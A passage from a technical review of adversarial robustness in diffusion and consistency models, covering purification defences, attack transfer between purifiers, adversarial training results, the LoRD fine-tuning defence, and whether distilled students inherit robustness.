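| ImageNet-100, 4/255 | DiffPure | 58.4% | 28.6% | 40.9 |
| ImageNet-100, 4/255 | CMAP | 61.9% | 39.9% | 63.2 |

CMAP's reported robustness is doubtful. When Zhang and colleagues doubled the perturbation budget on CIFAR-10 to 16/255, its accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 78.7 to 80.7 percent. The attack evidently wasn't finding CMAP's weak points, because a larger budget can't make a competent attack weaker when the attacker can still use the smaller perturbation.

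Zhang and colleagues also designed an attack specifically for CMAP. It searches over the consistency model's starting noise for a picture that the classifier gets wrong. CMAP kept 68 percent accuracy under this attack on CIFAR-10 and 47 percent on ImageNet-100, where the attack was weaker than the general one. Neither attack computes a gradient through CMAP's own search, and leaving out such gradients can matter a lot. In Lee and Kim's tests, DISCO, a purifier that doesn't use diffusion, kept 47 percent accuracy under BPDA but none when they attacked it using its real gradients.

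CMAP also works with some generators outside the three families. With a variational autoencoder in place of the consistency model, accuracy under attack was 58.8 percent on CIFAR-10 and 43.6 percent on ImageNet-100, and the ImageNet-100 result was better than the consistency model's. With a GAN, accuracy was only 45.8 percent even on clean CIFAR-10 pictures. CMAP needs a generator that is easy to search, and it doesn't use the score directly, so its success with a consistency model is only weak evidence about weaknesses that the families share.

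### From one purifier to another

An attacker has to take some purifier into account to defeat these defences. Perturbations computed on the classifier alone reduced its accuracy almost to zero, but they lowered the accuracy of DiffPure and the stochastic FlowPure by less than one percentage point each.

The purifier used for the attack doesn't have to match the target exactly. Lee and Kim use a shorter sampler as a surrogate, computing the perturbation through a few large steps and then applying it to the full purifier. This left DiffPure with 46.8 percent, close to the 45.8 percent that *ADBM* found with gradients through the full sampler. Perturbations therefore seem to transfer well between long and short samplers that use the same network. This makes it more plausible that a consistency model could serve as a surrogate for the diffusion model it came from, although its weights differ.

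The general attack on CMAP takes its gradients from a simulated noise-and-denoise process, so it tests transfer between two very different defences. CMAP mislabelled 24 percent of the attacked pictures, compared with about 11 percent of clean ones. Zhang and colleagues chose a noise level for the attack that also fooled the undefended classifier. A higher level raised CMAP's error rate to 28 percent. Some of the damage carried over, but measuring what share would require an attack through CMAP's own search.

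*TARO* reuses pictures perturbed against an older purifier, which is the most direct kind of test for transfer. Such tests need to control the noise. If an attack computed through a DDPM purifier fails on a consistency purifier, the cause may be a difference between the networks or different noise drawn by the second purifier. Liu and Wei's experiment with two sets of random numbers shows that the noise alone can account for most of a failure.

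A researcher could avoid this by giving both purifiers the same noisy picture, rescaled where necessary, and running the diffusion model with the ODE. Neither purifier would then draw further noise. With perfect networks they would return the same image, so any loss of attack strength would come from errors in the networks and the numerical solver. Repeating the test with fresh noise would show how much of the attack survives in practice.

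### Whether one step is easier to attack

A one-step purifier takes much less computation to attack. With Lee and Kim's settings, attacking one image through a 100-step sampler takes $200\times20\times100=400{,}000$ forward and backward passes through the network, while attacking it through a consistency model takes 4,000. An attacker who used 400,000 passes on the consistency model could average over 2,000 draws of noise instead of 20. According to Liu and Wei's analysis, better averaging would lower the measured robustness.

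A purifier doesn't necessarily become less robust when its gradients are easier to compute. When *ADBM* reduced the number of sampling steps and attacked with full gradients each time, DDPM became much less robust, but DDIM's robustness hardly changed. A consistency purifier resembles DDIM because both draw noise only at the start and then follow the ODE. So the many steps of a deterministic sampler appear to have protected it mainly by making the gradient hard to compute, and *DiffAttack* and later methods have largely removed that obstacle.

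On this reasoning, a consistency purifier that cleans each picture once should do about as well as DDIM under a strong attack. Its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 would be roughly 40 percent, or perhaps 10 percent if the attacker knows the noise. These figures are estimates from DDIM's results, because Li and colleagues mainly report certified accuracies for a majority vote rather than accuracies under attack. Anyone who replaces a diffusion purifier with a consistency model should expect attacks to take about a hundredth as much compute, and test the new purifier with correspondingly more averaging.

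## Whether adversarial training carries over

Adversarial training attacks a model while it learns in order to make it robust. One version improves the images of both diffusion and consistency models, so the training method transfers. It is much less certain whether it also makes them harder to attack. The direct tests used a DDPM, and there appears to be no published test of whether a consistency model inherits robustness from its diffusion teacher.

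To train a classifier adversarially, a program repeatedly searches for a small perturbation that makes the classifier mislabel a training picture. The program then adjusts the classifier's weights so that it gives the perturbed picture its original label.

### Why the prediction has to move

A classifier's answer should stay the same when the picture changes slightly. Briglia, Mirza and colleagues (2025) argue in *What is Adversarial Training for Diffusion Models?* that a diffusion model's noise prediction should instead change with the input, a property called equivariance.

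In the earlier worked example, DDPM turned a clean pixel value of 0.6 into a noisy value of 0.984, with a random draw of $z=1$. Suppose an attacker then adds 0.056 to the noisy value. If the network still predicts noise of 1, removing that noise gives a clean value of 0.663, so the perturbation stays in the image. To recover 0.6, the network has to predict 1.125, treating the perturbation as extra noise.

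Briglia and colleagues therefore add a second term to the ordinary loss:

$$\left\|\hat z(x_t,t)-z\right\|^2+w_t\left\|\hat z(x_t+\sigma\delta,\,t)-\left[\hat z(x_t,t)+\delta\right]\right\|^2$$

Here $\delta$ is the perturbation in units of the noise level $\sigma$, and $w_t$ is a weight. The new term penalises the network unless its prediction shifts by $\delta$ when the input does. To find $\delta$, the program starts from a random perturbation and takes one step in the direction that most changes the prediction.

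Adversarial training teaches a classifier to keep its label fixed when its input is perturbed. A CIFAR-10 model trained to keep its noise prediction fixed in the same way had an FID of 357, which means its images were useless.

The difference from classifiers depends on what the network outputs. If $D$ is the clean image implied by the noise prediction, then

$$\hat z(x_t+\sigma\delta)-\hat z(x_t)-\delta=-\frac{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}{\sigma}\left[D(x_t+\sigma\delta)-D(x_t)\right]$$

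The new term therefore penalises any change in the estimated clean image. A consistency model outputs an image directly, so the corresponding loss would keep its output fixed, much as adversarial training does for a classifier. For NCSN, the score should change by $-\delta/\sigma$. The method should be easy to convert to the other families, although Briglia and colleagues tested it only on DDPM networks.

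The formula also suggests a cost, because even an ideal denoiser's estimate changes somewhat with its input. In the earlier Gaussian example, penalising perturbations of size $p$ with weight $w$ changes the best denoiser's slope from $s^2/(s^2+t^2)$ to

$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+t^2+w\,p^2}$$

The network behaves as if its input were noisier than it is, so it removes too much detail and pulls images towards the average.

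### Results with corrupted data

The final version of *Why Adversarially Train Diffusion Models?* (Briglia, Mirza and colleagues, 2026) begins with synthetic data for which the correct distribution is known. These include points near a plane, three clusters in three dimensions, and butterfly pictures reduced to 25 directions of variation. It then turns to photographs, adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.2 to 90 percent of the training images without labeling which ones are noisy. The table gives FID against clean images, first for an ordinary DDPM and then for the adversarially trained one.

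| Data | Clean training images | Noise 0.1 | Noise 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 7.2 → 28.7 | 58.1 → 24.7 | 102.7 → 24.8 |
| CelebA faces | 3.5 → 19.8 | 54.9 → 14.5 | 96.0 → 16.5 |
| LSUN bedrooms | 9.9 → 57.1 | 53.8 → 44.1 | 95.9 → 44.3 |

Adversarial training helped a lot when the data were noisy but did considerable harm when they were clean. Both effects fit the Gaussian calculation, because a denoiser that removes too much detail also removes noise it should not have learned. The generated images looked smoother, with less background clutter.

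The direction of the perturbations mattered. With random perturbations instead of adversarial ones, the FID on noisy CIFAR-10 was 79 at the lower noise level and 68 at the higher one. Adversarial training takes about 2.5 times as long as ordinary DDPM training. On CelebA, using the new loss for only the last 100 epochs gave much of the benefit, with an FID of 23.3 at the lower noise level.

### Attacks on the sampler

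Briglia and colleagues also attacked the model as it generated images, because noisy training data isn't a deliberate attack. Their attack perturbs the partly generated image at a chosen share of the 1,000 sampling steps to divert the sampler's next step. It can change each value by up to one standard deviation of the noise for that step. The strongest version makes 20 updates per step and averages each gradient over five draws of noise.

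| Steps attacked | FID, ordinary DDPM | FID, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 57.6 | 25.9 |
| 500 | 132.7 | 61.2 |
| 750 | 196.0 | 100.2 |
| 1,000 | 248.6 | 132.6 |

The adversarially trained model did much better in every setting, which is the best direct evidence that this training protects a diffusion model. But an attacker who can alter images between sampling steps already controls the program and could replace its output. Briglia and colleagues present the attack as a way to study the model's sensitivity rather than as a realistic threat.

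The attack may also be weak. Its simplest version, with one update per step, raised the two models' FIDs to 243 and 128 when it attacked every step, so the extra updates and averaging added little. The attack tries to disturb the next step as much as possible, whereas a stronger one would compute gradients through the remaining steps and aim to spoil the finished image. The measured robustness of purification fell sharply when attacks used accurate gradients through the whole sampler, and the same could happen here.

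Oddly, the adversarially trained model had a lower (better) FID when the simplest attack targeted 250 steps than it had on clean CIFAR-10, 19.3 compared with 28.7. The perturbations may have restored some of the detail that training had removed, or the two tests may have used different settings.

### Training for the sampler's own mistakes

Wang and colleagues instead use adversarial training to help a network handle the mismatch, described earlier, between its training inputs and its sampling inputs.

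Ideally, the network would train on the inputs that the sampler actually produces, but generating them takes a lot of computation. Wang and colleagues instead use distributionally robust optimization, which minimises the worst loss over all input distributions within a certain Kullback–Leibler divergence of the training distribution. If the sampler's inputs fall within that range, the network will handle them too. The error bound then no longer grows with every step. If the worst-case loss at each step and the initial error are both below some value, the final error is too.

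They then prove that this problem is equivalent to ordinary noise prediction with a suitable perturbation added to each input. Since the right perturbation is unknown, they train against the worst one of limited length:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sup_{\|\delta\|\le\eta}\left\|\hat z_\theta(x_t+\delta,\,t)-\left(z+\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right)\right\|^2\right]$$

The perturbation $\delta$ is now in image units, so the correct prediction moves by $\delta/\sigma$. Briglia and colleagues propose the same equivariance, but they compare the perturbed prediction with the network's own prediction for the unperturbed input, while Wang and colleagues compare it with the true noise. Briglia and colleagues' comparison penalises the network's sensitivity more directly, which may be one reason it blurs images more.

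For a consistency model, the mismatch comes from the numerical solver's error during distillation, so Wang and colleagues look for the worst point near the solver's estimate $\hat x_t$:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sup_{\|\delta\|\le\eta}\lambda(t)\,d\!\left(h_\theta(x_{t'},t'),\;h_{\theta^-}(\hat x_t+\delta,\,t)\right)\right]$$

The required output does not change in this loss, as the conversion between noise and image predictions suggests. They also derive a version for consistency training without a teacher, but test only a distilled model. The version without a teacher adds $\delta$ to the less noisy of the two training points.

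Each gradient calculation updates both the perturbation and the weights, which made training 2.6 times as fast as with a standard search for perturbations. The images were about as good or better.

### Image quality at each step count

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained pixel-space diffusion model. The table compares the model's FID after ordinary fine-tuning and after the same number of adversarial training updates. The random sampler is a version of the DDPM sampler.

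| Data and sampler | 5 steps | 8 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random | 36.9 → 37.2 | 26.1 → 23.6 | 21.9 → 15.9 | 10.6 → 6.6 | 4.3 → 3.3 |
| CIFAR-10, DDIM | 29.3 → 26.4 | 15.1 → 13.0 | 12.1 → 9.3 | 6.8 → 4.4 | 4.2 → 3.1 |
| ImageNet, random | 78.9 → 45.7 | 34.0 → 23.8 | 27.8 → 19.2 | 12.8 → 8.3 | 5.3 → 4.0 |
| ImageNet, DDIM | 60.3 → 43.0 | 20.3 → 16.1 | 15.0 → 12.2 | 8.3 → 6.2 | 5.5 → 4.7 |
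| ImageNet, DPM-Solver | 27.8 → 17.4 | 10.0 → 6.6 | 7.2 → 5.8 | 4.6 → 4.6 | 4.2 → 4.3 |

Adversarial training helped with both random and deterministic samplers. With 100 or 200 steps the gains were mostly smaller, and in a few cases the images became slightly worse. This fits the explanation that a sampler taking a few large steps gives the network less accurate inputs.

In the consistency-model experiment, Stable Diffusion 1.5 was distilled into a latent consistency model twice, once with the ordinary loss and once with the adversarial loss. FID was measured on images generated for 30,000 captions.

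| Training | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.4 | 12.6 | 11.6 | 12.6 |
| Adversarial | 23.3 | 11.3 | 10.3 | 10.7 |

The images improved at every step count, and they matched their captions at least as well as before. The largest relative gain, 15 percent, came at eight steps, where the ordinary model's images were worse than at four. Adversarial training may therefore have reduced the errors that build up over repeated steps.

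### Better images are not evidence of robustness

These results show that one training idea improves image quality in two families of models, but Wang and colleagues did not run a deliberate attack, so the results do not show that either family resists one. "Better Adversarial Robustness" in their title refers to the training method and to robustness against the model's own errors. Briglia and colleagues make the same criticism.

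The training perturbations were also much smaller than typical attacks. On CIFAR-10, the best setting took at most five steps of length 0.1, so no perturbation could be longer than 0.5, compared with about 3.5 for an attack with a budget of 8/255. For the latent consistency model, the limit was 0.15, spread over 16,384 numbers.

Larger perturbations might make the model more robust but would probably worsen the images, so the best setting for image quality may be a poor one for defence. On CIFAR-10, increasing the step length from 0.1 to 0.5 raised the FID from 37 to 64 with five sampling steps and from 15.9 to 27.6 with ten.

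A further weakness of the consistency loss as a defence is that, unlike the diffusion loss, it never directly trains the model to give the right output for a perturbed input. The perturbed point goes into the network with running-average weights $\theta^-$, but training adjusts $\theta$. Training therefore moves the model's output for an ordinary input towards the averaged network's output for a perturbed one. A simple variant would be to perturb $x_{t'}$ instead, then test the trained model with a gradient attack.

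### A defence for fine-tuning latent models

Zhu and Huang (2026), in *A Low-Rank Defense Method for Adversarial Attack on Diffusion Models*, tested adversarial training against ACE, Zheng and colleagues' fixed-target attack on latent diffusion models. ACE perturbs photographs so that fine-tuning on them goes wrong. The "defender" here is the person fine-tuning the model, so a successful defence removes the protection that a photograph's owner added.

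The defence, LoRD, builds on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a large weight matrix $W$ unchanged and trains a correction $BA$ made from two much smaller matrices. LoRD adds a second correction and a switch:

$$\text{output}=Wx+c\,BAx+g(x)\,c\,B'Ax$$

Here $c$ is a constant, and $g(x)$ is the output, between 0 and 1, of a small network trained to recognise perturbed images. Ideally, $g$ is near 0 for a clean photograph, which switches the second correction off, and near 1 for a perturbed one. Zhu and Huang first train these parts on 1,000 images and their perturbed copies, then fine-tune the model on the attacked photographs in the usual way. The table gives the FID of the resulting images.

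| Fine-tuning on attacked photographs | CelebA-HQ faces | VGGFace2 faces | Landscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 154 | 183 | 133 |
| Adversarial training with one correction | 147 | 153 | 150 |
| LoRD | 101 | 138 | 95 |

Ordinary adversarial training helped only a little with faces and made landscapes worse, so the second correction and switch were important. A likely reason LoRD succeeded is that the model had already learned to denoise perturbed photographs before fine-tuning began. If Zheng and colleagues are right that the attack works by teaching the model a harmful correction, the model would then have less to correct.

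Zhu and Huang tested LoRD only against ACE, using perturbations designed without LoRD in mind. An attacker who knew about LoRD could try to fool its switch as well as the denoising network. Zhu and Huang also tested only Stable Diffusion. LoRD does not require a network that predicts noise, so someone could add it to a latent consistency model, but its success would depend on how that model responds to perturbed photographs.

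### Whether a student inherits robustness

If robustness survived distillation, a developer could train one robust diffusion model and distil fast, robust consistency models from it. Research on classifiers gives mixed evidence. Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, found that a student can inherit much of its teacher's robustness even when it learns only from clean images. But *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?* (2021) reports that standard distillation fails to preserve robustness. It proposes training the student to match the teacher's input gradients as well as the teacher's outputs. Under certain assumptions, the student is then provably at least as robust as the teacher.

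A more robust teacher doesn't always produce a more robust student. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) found that students became more robust when more of the perturbed images made to fool them also fooled the teacher. A student similar enough to its teacher to inherit its robustness may therefore also share its remaining weaknesses, allowing attacks to transfer directly between them.

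Consistency distillation matches the teacher's outputs but not its gradients, so the 2021 result is a reason to doubt that the student inherits the teacher's robustness. However, distillation uses noisy inputs, and the earlier calculation showed that two networks that agree on typical noisy images must have similar gradients after averaging over the noise. The student also usually starts from the teacher's weights. These two facts suggest that the student could inherit some robustness, at least to perturbations that are small compared with the noise. On the other hand, the student models in Vouitsis and colleagues' experiments did not follow their teacher's trajectories closely.

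The closest experiment on image generators tested a different defence, concept erasure, which changes a text-to-image model so that it can no longer draw something unsafe. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) applied existing erasure methods to distilled models, which generate images in a few steps. The methods worked much less well than on full-step models, whether researchers applied them before or after distillation or transferred them from the teacher model. The paper suggests that the methods fail because distilled models generate images differently from the models the methods were designed for. It proposes making erasure part of distillation.

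The result is a reason not to assume that a student keeps its teacher's defences, although erasing a concept is different from resisting a perturbation. A direct test would be to distil one consistency model from an ordinary diffusion model and another from an adversarially trained one, then compute new attacks on each student. Adding a third student, distilled from the ordinary teacher with an adversarial loss, would show whether it is better to make the teacher robust or to train for robustness during distillation.
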